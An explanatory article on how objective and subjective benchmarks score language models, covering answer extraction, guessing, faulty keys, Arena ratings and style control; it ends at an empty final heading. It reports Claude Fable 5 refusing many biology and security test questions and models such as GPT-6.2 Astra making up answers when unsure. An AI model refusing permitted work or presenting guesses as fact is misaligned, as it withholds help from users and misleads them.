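# Objective and subjective benchmarks for large language models, and why their results can diverge

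## What makes a benchmark objective or subjective?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. Researchers compare these models using benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. An objective benchmark, like an arithmetic quiz, scores answers using a fixed answer key or a program. A subjective benchmark, like an essay competition, relies instead on the judgement of a person or another model. The same model can rank near the top on one kind of benchmark and much lower on the other.

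Objective and subjective benchmarks both use a score to represent something that cannot be observed directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the stored answer. The paper reviews 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. For at least part of the score, 81.3% used exact matching, 17.1% used an LLM judge (a language model prompted to score an answer or choose between two), and 13.0% used human ratings. The shares overlap because many benchmarks mix methods.

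### From base model to assistant

Developers build a chat assistant in stages. They first train a network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, which produces a base model. The base model has absorbed a great deal of information, but it only continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions of the same sort instead of answering it.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate good example answers to prompts. In preference optimization, people or judge models compare several answers to the same prompt, and developers train the model to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model learns to predict the raters' choices and its predictions serve as the reward. Preference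 optimization therefore trains on the same kind of judgment that a subjective benchmark records.

The history of the two families follows these stages fairly closely. In 2018 and 2019 the standard tests were GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tasks. Models reached human-level scores on each within about a year. In response, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, on which the largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. This format suits base models, which only need to rank four letters. After chatbots arrived, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) argued in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that tests like MMLU could not effectively tell post-trained models from their base models, although users strongly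 preferred the post-trained ones. They added Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between the answers of two unnamed models, and MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions whose answers a strong LLM can mark. *Toward Generalizable Evaluation in the LLM Era*, by Cao, Hong and colleagues, describes the wider change as two shifts, from testing single tasks to testing broad capabilities and from manual to automated evaluation.

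### What settles an answer, and who marks it

The usual definitions combine the question of what determines whether an answer is good with the separate question of who marks it. *OpenCompass* (2026), which describes an evaluation platform from Shanghai AI Laboratory, reserves objective evaluation for tasks with a definitive correct answer, where software compares the output with an answer key. Subjective evaluation covers open-ended tasks such as creative writing, which an LLM judge typically scores. But a model or a person can also mark answers against a key.

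| What settles the answer | A program marks | A person marks | A model marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stored key | MMLU, or GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | A teacher with an answer sheet | An LLM decides whether a free-form answer matches the key |
| A program's test | Unit tests on code; IFEval, which checks instructions such as a minimum word count | – | – |
| A judgement against written criteria | – | A doctor works through a checklist | An LLM works through the same checklist |
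| An overall judgement | – | Chatbot Arena votes | MT-Bench scores |

The upper two rows are objective and the lower two subjective, regardless of column. The column affects how fast, expensive and reliable the grading is. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, divides graders into code, models and people. Code is fast, cheap and reproducible, but it rejects valid answers that arrive in an unexpected form. Model graders can handle free text, but their verdicts can vary between runs and need calibration against human graders. Human grading is the standard, but it is slow and expensive.

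Several common arrangements are hard to place in the grid. One uses an LLM judge only to check answers against a key. If the key holds "1/2" and the reply ends "so the chance is fifty percent", a program that compares strings will mark the reply wrong, but an LLM judge can correct the mistake. The OpenCompass platform offers a cascade in which a rule-based checker runs first and the judge reviews only the answers it rejects. The judge can add marks but not remove them, so its errors can only raise a score. Such a benchmark is still objective because the judge is answering a question with a right answer that anyone can look up, though the judge's mistakes still affect the results.

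IFEval's prompts look like the open-ended writing tasks that judges usually score, but each includes a constraint that a program can verify, such as a keyword that must appear three times. The score therefore doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. It measures only whether the model met the constraint, so a worthless reply can still pass.

Rubrics are the hardest to classify as objective or subjective. A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, that experts write to grade answers. For HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 medical dialogues, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the method. In *Xpertbench* (2026), a model grades answers to each professional task against 15 to 40 weighted checkpoints. Like an answer key, a rubric is written before anyone sees an answer and is the same for every model, but a person or model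 must still decide whether an answer meets each criterion.

Some rubric criteria require more judgement than others. Checking whether a response "names the correct setting" is almost like using an answer key, while whether it "is reassuring" remains a matter of opinion. For *HelpBench* (2026), a benchmark of advice on privacy, safety and security, researchers scored one randomly chosen model response per question by hand, then had a model apply the same rubric. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.96 on factual criteria and 0.78 on criteria about delivery. These figures are probably closer to a best case than to what an untuned rubric would give, because the researchers refined the delivery criteria until agreement stopped improving. A rubric benchmark is subjective because no answer key settles criteria such as reassurance, but it can be very close to objective.

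### One medical question, asked two ways

A multiple-choice test might include a question about which painkiller is usually the safest choice for a patient who has a headache and takes warfarin, a drug that slows clotting. The options are (A) aspirin, (B) ibuprofen, (C) naproxen and (D) paracetamol. The answer key lists D because the other three add to the risk of bleeding. Model P answers D and earns one point, while Model Q answers B and earns none. MMLU's medical questions have the same form but are much harder. In one, the model must work out from three blood-test results after a neck operation which of four vessels the surgeon damaged.

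Suppose a patient now asks, "I'm on warfarin and my head is killing me. What can I take?" Model P replies only "Paracetamol." Model Q writes three tidy paragraphs that express sympathy, suggest ibuprofen with food, and list signs that call for a visit to an emergency department, including a recent fall, confusion and sudden severe pain. A pharmacist would reject Q's reply because it suggests ibuprofen. A rater without medical training may well prefer it, which would reverse the order of the two models.

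The flip in that case comes from a rater's mistake, but a flip can also happen without one. If one word of Q's conversational answer were changed so that it recommended paracetamol, the pharmacist would choose Q too, even though Q had missed the test item. The pharmacist would have good reason, since a headache in someone on warfarin can be a sign of bleeding in the brain and P gave no warning. The test item required only the name of a drug, but good advice also required judging what this patient needed to hear.

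A rubric still depends on judgment, because somebody has to set the weights. In the earlier example with the ibuprofen reply, a rubric might give four points for naming paracetamol, two for listing the danger signs and one for clear wording. P would then score 5 and Q would score 3. If the first two weights were swapped, P would score 3 and Q would score 5, although the replies are the same. Most doctors would defend the first set of weights here, and a more careful rubric would subtract points for dangerous advice, but both choices rest on expert opinion about what matters.

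Real models show the same reversal. Zheng and colleagues compared LLaMA-13B, a base model, with a smaller model they had fine-tuned, a version of Vicuna-7B trained on about 3,000 selected conversations. On MMLU, the base model scored 47.0 and the fine-tuned model scored 37.3. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 gave marks out of ten, the base model scored 2.61 and the fine-tuned model scored 5.95.

"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" includes an exchange in which LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B both correctly answered an MMLU question about what happens to the money supply when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds. The user then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B repeated variations on its first sentence, while Vicuna-13B gave three developed examples. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred Vicuna-13B's response and called it accurate. However, one of its examples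 had bond purchases pushing mortgage rates up, when they normally push them down. The preference was still reasonable, because LLaMA-13B gave no usable example, but a preference for one answer is weak evidence that everything in it is true.

### Reliability, validity and rank correlation

A benchmark can be objective without being trustworthy, or subjective without being arbitrary. Psychological testing distinguishes reliability, which is how far a measurement gives the same result when repeated, from validity, which is how far it captures what it is meant to measure. A program that counts words is perfectly reliable but has almost no validity as a measure of good writing.

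In an objective benchmark, only the marking is objective. People choose the questions and write the answer keys. For MMLU, students collected 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, and Hendrycks and colleagues used multiple choice partly because generated text is hard to evaluate. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that deciding to automate grading can lead testers to measure what a machine can easily score instead of what they wanted to know. Bean and colleagues point out that exams without calculators use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks in their review came with any evidence of validity.

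Answer keys can also be wrong about what counts as success. Anthropic reports that a test marked its model Claude Opus 4.5 as failing a flight-booking problem after the model found a loophole in the airline's policy and reached a better outcome for the customer than the test's designers had foreseen.

Subjective scores can be stable even when individual raters often disagree. When Zheng and colleagues had expert raters, mostly graduate students, compare pairs of answers, two raters agreed on 81% of the votes in which neither declared a tie, compared with 50% expected by chance. With ties included, agreement on first-turn answers was 63%, compared with 33% by chance. This agreement is middling for single votes, but an average over thousands of votes can be very stable because random disagreements largely cancel out. Averaging does not remove biases that raters share. If they always favoured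 the longer answer, the results would be highly consistent, and collecting more votes would never reveal that the benchmark was measuring length. Objective scores can also vary, because a model may answer the same question differently on another run, yet only 16.0% of the reviewed benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

One way to check a benchmark's validity is to compare its scores with those from other benchmarks meant to measure the same thing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that if several tests all measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on tests of different abilities. If they correlated equally with everything, the scores would not be evidence of mathematical reasoning in particular.

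For comparing benchmarks the usual tool is rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how similarly two benchmarks order the same models. The common version is Spearman's rho. Rank the models on each benchmark, take the difference d between each model's two ranks, and, where there are no ties, compute

rho = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. Identical orders give 1 and exactly reversed orders give −1. Suppose that five models finish 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on an exam and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 in human ratings. Four of them have moved by one place, so Σd² is 4 and rho is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

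Because rho uses only ranks, it can compare an exam percentage with a rating on a different scale. It also discards the size of the gaps, so two models with nearly equal scores count as much as two with very different scores. Rho also depends heavily on which models are included. Suppose two benchmarks rank ten models, agreeing exactly on the order of the weaker five but reversing the order of the stronger five. Σd² is then 40 and rho is 0.76, which most people would call strong agreement. Someone choosing among the five best models would still get opposite advice from the two benchmarks on every pair.

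## What does a score on a knowledge or reasoning test measure?

A model's score on an objective test of knowledge or reasoning depends partly on what the model knows. It also depends on which questions the test's makers kept, how a program extracts answers from the replies, how often guesses succeed and how many answers in the key are wrong. Four tests appear often in published comparisons.

| Test | Questions | Format | Who wrote the questions | Score from blind guessing |
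|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 in the test set | Four options | Exam setters; students collected them online | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | Up to ten options | Mostly existing sources, including MMLU | About 10% |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | Four options | Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry | 25% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) | 2,500 | Mostly short answers | Subject experts around the world | Close to zero on short answers |

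MMLU has 14,042 test questions, according to *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). Many of its subjects have a level in their name. Hendrycks and colleagues took the questions for "Professional Psychology" from practice questions for a psychologists' licensing exam, and for "High School Psychology" they used questions like those on American Advanced Placement exams.

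*MMLU-Pro* (2024) describes a harder version of MMLU. It removes trivial and faulty questions, adds ones that need more reasoning, and raises the number of answer options from four to ten. A little over half of the questions come from MMLU, and GPT-4 drafted the extra wrong options. The test covers 14 fields, according to *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026).

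GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) has 448 questions, which specialists wrote so that a clever outsider would fail even with a search engine. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts with or pursuing a doctorate in the field got 65% right, while skilled people from other fields got 34%, even after spending more than half an hour per question with unrestricted web access. The Diamond subset keeps the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% on this subset when the benchmark came out.

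*Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE, 2025) was a response to models passing 90% on MMLU. It describes each question as having one unambiguous answer that a quick search will not turn up. *ReThinker* (2026) reports that, of the 2,158 questions without images, 76% call for a short answer and 24% are multiple choice, and that 45% are mathematics. An HLE score is therefore to a large degree a mathematics score. The organisers also tried submitted questions on leading models and kept those the models got wrong, which partly explains the very low scores at launch.

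### Which tests still separate the best models

AI labs publish comparison tables when they release a model. OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, has scores for six models on GPQA Diamond and for four on HLE with tools, usually web search and code execution.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | HLE with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 57.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.3% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | – |
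| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7% | 65.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7% | 63.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6% | 63.8% |

On GPQA Diamond, the first and last models are 3.4 points apart, or about seven questions. On HLE, the scores of four of the same models span 7.8 points, and GPT-6 Astra, which ranks first on GPQA Diamond, ranks last of the four. Each score is the model's best result at any effort setting, and taking the best of several runs tends to raise scores slightly.

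The HLE column also measures how well a model searches and calculates. Claude Fable 5 scored 63.8% there, but 55.5% when Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, gave it the text-only questions. Tools probably account for part of the gap, but the two sets of questions also differ.

Publishers have begun to drop the older tests. The table that Google DeepMind released for Gemini 4 includes none of the four. Artificial Analysis' current test list leaves out GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. It measures general knowledge with HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 questions, and AA-Omniscience, a set of 3,000 factual questions with open answers. On each of these, only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

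Older tests that cannot rank the six models in OpenAI's table can still easily rank less capable ones. Google's open Gemma 4 models, the smallest of which can run on a phone, score from 60.0% to 85.2% on MMLU-Pro and from 43.4% to 84.3% on GPQA Diamond.

### From a reply to a mark

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each one, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A tester can use these probabilities to mark a multiple-choice question without having the model write anything. The prompt contains the question, the lettered options and the word "Answer:", often after five solved examples. A program then compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token and takes the most probable letter as the model's choice.

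In the earlier question about a painkiller for a patient on warfarin, the key lists D, paracetamol. A model that gives D a probability of 0.30, B 0.12, A 0.08 and C 0.05 earns the point because D is the most probable of the four letters, even though the remaining 0.45 goes to tokens that are not option letters. In conversation, the same model might well have started its reply with something other than D.

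Some testers compare the probabilities of the option texts instead of the letters, so the wording of the options can affect the score. Suppose the options include "paracetamol", which is correct, and "ibuprofen", but not "acetaminophen", the American name for paracetamol. A model that gives 0.35 to "acetaminophen", 0.20 to "paracetamol" and 0.25 to "ibuprofen" has put more than half of its probability on the right drug, but the program picks ibuprofen because it compares only the listed options. Wording the prompt so that the model puts more probability on those options does not always improve accuracy, as *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) reports.

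Scoring a model by the letter it chooses tests more than knowledge, because the model also has to match the answer to its letter. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) examined this in three sizes of the Chinchilla model. The researchers scored MMLU both by letter and by option text, and worded the end of the prompt so that the model would not split its probability among nearly identical tokens for the same letter. They also created a test that requires no facts, in which the model only has to choose the option containing a token named in the question. A model that fails this test will do badly on lettered multiple-choice exams even if it knows the answers.

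The other method is to let the model write out its reasoning and then find its answer in the text. The tester prompts the model to end with a line in a fixed form, such as "Answer: D". A program then searches the reply for that pattern and compares the letter with the answer key. Artificial Analysis marks multiple-choice tests this way. For the short answers in HLE-Diamond, it uses a language model to check whether the reply and the key mean the same thing.

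A model can score higher when it works through a problem in writing before answering. *MMLU-Pro* found that written reasoning improved results on the new test, in contrast to the original MMLU, and took this as a sign that the new questions need more reasoning. Scores based on option probabilities are therefore not really comparable with scores based on written answers, even on the same questions. Alzahrani and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, found that small changes to MMLU, such as reordering the options or selecting the answer by another method, moved models by up to eight places in a ranking.

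A model that writes out its answer can lose points because of format alone. It may end with "so paracetamol is the safest" where the program expects a letter, or it may reach the length limit before stating its final answer. If a model has the right answer to 85% of the questions but the program cannot read one reply in twenty, its score falls to about 81%. Better extraction rules or an LLM marker can recover some of these points.

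Refusals can lower a score far more. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* reports that the model refused many questions, especially on biology and computer security, so the testers passed each refused question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* gives a GPQA Diamond score of 93.18% with this substitute and 55.56% when refusals counted as wrong answers. Neither score is a clean measure of what Fable 5 knows about science, because the higher one includes another model's answers and the lower one counts questions that Fable 5 never tried. The lower score may still be more useful to a biologist choosing an assistant, because it accounts for refusals.

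### Guessing and sampling error

On a multiple-choice test, a model also gets credit for lucky guesses. Suppose it knows a share k of the answers and picks at random among four options for the rest. Its expected score is

score = k + (1 − k)/4

A score of 0.70 gives k = (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.60, so a model that scores 70% may know only 60% of the answers. With ten options, the same score would mean knowing about 67%. The correction matters most for weak models. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9% on MMLU, which corresponds to knowing about 25% of the answers.

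The formula treats knowledge as all or nothing, which it rarely is. A model that can rule out two wrong options out of four will guess right half the time, and the formula counts some of those correct guesses as full knowledge. The corrected score is still better than the raw score for comparing a four-option test with a ten-option test.

Luck also enters through the choice of questions. The 198 questions in GPQA Diamond stand in for all the similar questions that specialists might have written, and another 198 would have produced a slightly different score. The standard error, which is the typical size of this chance variation, is

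√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. For a score of 80% on 198 questions it is √(0.8 × 0.2/198), or about 2.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, from about 74% to 86%. On MMLU's 14,042 questions, the standard error at the same score is only about 0.3 points. Running the same model again and averaging the results will smooth out variation between runs, but it does nothing about the small number of questions.

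When two models take the same test, the choice of questions affects both scores, so the fairest comparison uses the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose two models score 96% and 93% on GPQA Diamond, a gap of six questions, and they differ on ten questions, with the higher-scoring model right on eight and the other right on two. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in nine. That is weak evidence that the higher-scoring model is better, and the gaps between adjacent models in OpenAI's table are even smaller.

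### When a wrong answer costs something

Suppose two models each know 60 answers on a test of 100 four-option questions. One replies "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60, while the other guesses and scores about 70. Most people would rather take advice from the first model, but it will rank lower on the leaderboard. Guessing also raises the expected score on open-ended questions, since a guess with a one-in-a-hundred chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average and "I don't know" earns none.

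Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) build on this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that models continue to hallucinate, or present false statements as fact, partly because most of the influential benchmarks give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so tuning a model for these benchmarks encourages confident guessing. They propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the deduction in the prompt.

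If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses c points, and the model's answer has a probability p of being right, attempting the question gains p − c(1 − p) points on average. This is positive only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). The confidence threshold for answering is therefore 50% when the deduction is one point, 75% when it is three, and 90% when it is nine. The test needs to state the deduction to the model, because it determines which answers are worth giving.

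The AA-Omniscience index adds one point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and leaves the total unchanged when the model declines, on a scale from −100 to 100. Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of questions a model answered rather than declined, among those it did not get right. Claude Fable 5 scored 40 on the index in June 2026, seven points above the previous leader (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

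Fable 5.1 had a higher hallucination rate than its predecessor, Fable 5. It attempted 72.6% of the questions it failed to get right, compared with 63.6% for Fable 5, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the two models' index scores were level. A score of 40 requires about 63% right answers at Fable 5's hallucination rate and about 65% at Fable 5.1's, so a test that didn't deduct points for wrong answers would have shown a gain of about two points. AA-Omniscience showed no gain because the extra wrong answers cancelled out the extra right ones.

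The company's overall Intelligence Index now counts the two parts separately, with a weight of 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucinations. This gives stronger models more reason to decline questions they are unsure of. If a model is sure of 60% of the answers and declines the rest, trying one more question raises its expected total only if its chance of being right is above about 56%. For a model that is sure of 80%, the threshold is about 71%, because it declines fewer questions and each wrong answer therefore raises its hallucination rate more.

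A model can score high on accuracy and still often make up answers. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second in accuracy on AA-Omniscience, but its hallucination rate at its highest effort setting was 59%, meaning that when it lacked an answer, it made one up more often than not. The accuracy score alone does not show this.

### Faults in the questions

Some of the answer keys are wrong. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2024) had people recheck 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each subject, and estimated that 6.49% of the test's questions contain errors. In virology, 57% of the questions they checked had a fault. The faults include wrong answers in the key, unclear questions, and questions with several correct options. Testers can use the rechecked set, MMLU-Redux, to leave out or correct the bad questions.

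Errors in a test's answer key limit what a high score can mean. If 5% of the key's answers are wrong, a model with perfect knowledge will score 95%. A model that scores higher must have repeated some of the key's mistakes, perhaps because the test was in its training data. Differences among models that score above 90% on MMLU are therefore a poor measure of differences in knowledge.

The problem appears to be worse in parts of HLE. In 2025, FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions and found published evidence that conflicted with the answer key for about 29% of them. In a later review, HLE's organisers put the figure at about 18%. Even the lower estimate is hard to reconcile with HLE's aim of unambiguous, easily verified answers. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that passed its checks, and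 the organisers started a version that they keep revising.

The way the organisers chose questions may explain part of this. They kept questions on which leading models' answers didn't match the key, so a question with a wrong key would pass if the models answered it correctly. GPQA Diamond instead keeps a question only if two experts independently reach the answer in the key. As a result, it probably has fewer wrong keys, but it also excludes questions on which competent specialists disagree.

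Models can also favour a position in the list of options. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Chujie Zheng and colleagues (2023) moved all the correct answers on MMLU to the same letter. LLaMA-30B's score rose from about 53% to 68% when the answer was always A, and fell to about 41% when it was always D, although the model's knowledge had not changed. The simplest fix is to ask each question with the options in several orders and average the results. The paper also proposes a method that needs less computation, which estimates the model's preference for each letter from a small sample and then subtracts it. Today's best models score above 90%, which leaves little room for an effect as large as LLaMA-30B's.

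The wording of the prompt has a smaller effect. *MMLU-Pro* tested 24 prompt styles and found that scores varied by 4 to 5% on MMLU and by about 2% on its own benchmark. Two scores that differ by less than these amounts are comparable only if the testers used the same prompt.

The options in multiple-choice questions give away information about which one is right. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored about 41% on MMLU-Pro, where random guessing gives about 10%. Increasing the number of options from four to ten lowers the score from random guessing, but wrong options can still differ from right ones in style or detail, and a model can learn the difference. The experiment shows that these clues exist, but not how much an ordinary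 model relies on them when it can also read the question.

The researchers propose removing the options and having a second model check the free answer against the key. On questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, they found that even small recent models did this about as consistently as people do, while multiple-choice marks agreed poorly with human grading of the free answers. The method works only for questions that still have one definite answer without the options, which rules out questions like "Which of the following is true?"

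### What the score leaves out

Even a test with a perfect key, no clues in the options and enough questions needs evidence of validity, which nearly half of the benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues lacked. For a test labelled "scientific reasoning", this evidence might be that scores predict how well models do on new scientific problems, or that models lose points when someone changes a problem so that the memorised solution no longer works. On GPQA, experts scored 65% and outsiders 34%. This gap is some evidence of validity because it shows that training in a field helps people answer, but it doesn't show that models get their answers the same way.

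Marking only the final answer leaves out the reasoning that led to it. A model that makes two errors that cancel out gets the same point as one that reasons correctly, and a model that reasons well but makes a mistake in the last line gets nothing. The four tests also use questions that someone has already made precise. A person who asks for help often leaves out a fact that the answer depends on, and a good adviser would notice and ask for it, but a model taking these tests has nobody to ask.

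Tests answered with a single letter or number also can't show what a model would leave out of a longer answer. GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than its predecessor on the Intelligence Index, but Artificial Analysis found that it scored 14 points lower on SWE-Atlas-QnA, a test of questions about code, because it was more likely to omit key facts from its answers.

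## What does a human preference rating measure?

A human preference rating measures how often people choose a model's answers over other models' answers, on whatever questions those people ask. The best-known ratings come from Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became a company called LMArena, and took its present name in January 2026. Arena sells evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, according to its *FAQ*.

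### From a vote to a rating

A visitor to Arena types any prompt, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation with both, then picks a winner, declares a tie, or chooses "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names. Votes cast after that don't count, which makes it harder for people to vote for a favourite company.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that the platform asks people to compare responses instead of scoring them because it is hard to get a large crowd to use the same scoring scale. The platform chooses the models for each comparison and pairs models of similar strength more often, since those results are the least certain.

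Arena leaves some votes out of its leaderboard. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* describes filters that remove conversations in which the user tries to find out a model's name, limit how often the same prompt can count, and exclude people whose votes look arbitrary. The limit on repeated prompts alone removes about 10% of votes. Arena also turns one in ten ordinary single-model chats into a battle, and since May 2026 it has counted those votes too. They favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the chat, so Arena now corrects for both biases.

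To turn votes into a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model one number, its rating. A computer searches for the set of ratings that makes the recorded votes most probable. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A is rated 100 points above its opponent, its expected win rate is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 64%. A tie counts as half a win for each side, so 64% could mean 50 wins, 28 ties and 22 losses in 100 battles.

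The formula also predicts results for models that have not been compared directly. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 points above C, then A should score about 76% against C. This greatly reduces the number of votes needed, but it assumes that strength is a single quantity. If C is good at the tasks that A does badly, a single rating for each model cannot represent that.

Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, because the level of the scale is arbitrary. Arena once set it by fixing an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114. On a recent list of the top performers at each price, Arena rated Claude Fable 5 at 1506, Gemini 3.8 Flash at 1493 and Granite 4.1 8B, a small open model, at 1306. By the formula, Fable 5 would score 52% against Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% against Granite.

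Each rating comes with a confidence interval. In the method Chiang and colleagues describe, a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own, so several models can share first place. New models have fewer votes. Researchers at the University of Michigan (2025) found that Bradley–Terry ratings were accurate only when comparisons were spread evenly across models, and that a new model could look stronger than it was. Arena gives more weight to battles between models that appear rarely. This corrects the imbalance but widens the intervals, because the result then depends more on a small number of votes.

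### How few votes can change first place

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. They estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, dropped the most influential votes and recalculated the ratings to confirm the change.

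| Data | Results dropped to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, LLM judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Search Arena, human votes | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the two Chatbot Arena votes, one version of GPT-4 lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing those votes moved it above another version of GPT-4. Unexpected results like these have the most influence on a rating. If the formula gives a model a 95% chance of winning, a loss has 19 times as much influence on its rating as a win.

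This is a worst case, and losing two votes at random would almost never have the same effect. The result shows that the top two models were nearly tied, so their order meant very little, but it doesn't suggest that the 40th model might be the best. Shared ranks reduce the problem, but Huang and colleagues also found models that held first place alone, even allowing for confidence intervals, and lost that position when a small fraction of the votes was removed.

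MT-Bench's ranking was much more robust. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because it used expert raters and carefully written questions. It also compares only six models, and a ranking is harder to overturn when the models' scores are further apart. Their Chatbot Arena data cover models from 2024 and earlier, but newer models can also have very close scores. On Arena's price list, Claude Opus 4.6 is one point below Claude Fable 5, which gives Fable 5 an expected score of 50.1% against it.

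### Adjusting for style

Voters tend to prefer long, well-formatted answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the research group that then ran the platform, introduced an adjustment called style control. It adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry calculation:

log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + a × length + b × headers + c × lists + d × bold text

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Each style term is the difference between the two answers' values on a style feature, such as length, divided by the sum of those values and put on a common scale. Twenty extra tokens therefore matter much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, where the ratio is 0.33, than between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, where it is 0.02.

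The calculation can separate style from strength because a model's answers are longer than its opponent's in some battles and shorter in others. If the model wins more often when its answer is longer, the calculation attributes the extra wins to the length term rather than to the model's strength.

Length mattered far more than formatting. Its coefficient was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Between two equally strong models, an answer one unit longer on the common scale would win about 56% of the time, equivalent to an advantage of roughly 43 rating points. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long answers contain more lists.

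| Model (August 2024) | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Style control can overcorrect for length. LMSYS acknowledged that length may correlate with quality, for instance when an answer to a reasoning problem includes the steps. In the earlier warfarin example, the list of danger signs made Model Q's reply both longer and more useful. If models often win this way, style control will attribute part of the benefit to length and give too little credit to models that add useful content. Only an experiment that varied length while keeping the content the same could separate the two effects.

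This kind of adjustment can also remove too little, because it covers only the features somebody has chosen to measure and cannot detect a false claim in a short, plain answer. In a later analysis, Arena added emoji and tone, and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick both fell in the ranking after this adjustment. Meta had customised that version of Maverick for human preference, according to an Arena statement quoted by Willison (2025).

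The adjustment may also need to differ between kinds of task. In August 2025, Arena found that style had different effects on answers based on web searches, and left the leaderboard for those answers unadjusted while it investigated.

A style-controlled rating estimates how a model would do if its answers matched its rivals' in length and formatting, which is useful for comparing the content of the answers. But someone choosing an assistant will get answers in the model's usual style, so the unadjusted rating may be a better guide to whether people like using it.

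### Whose questions count

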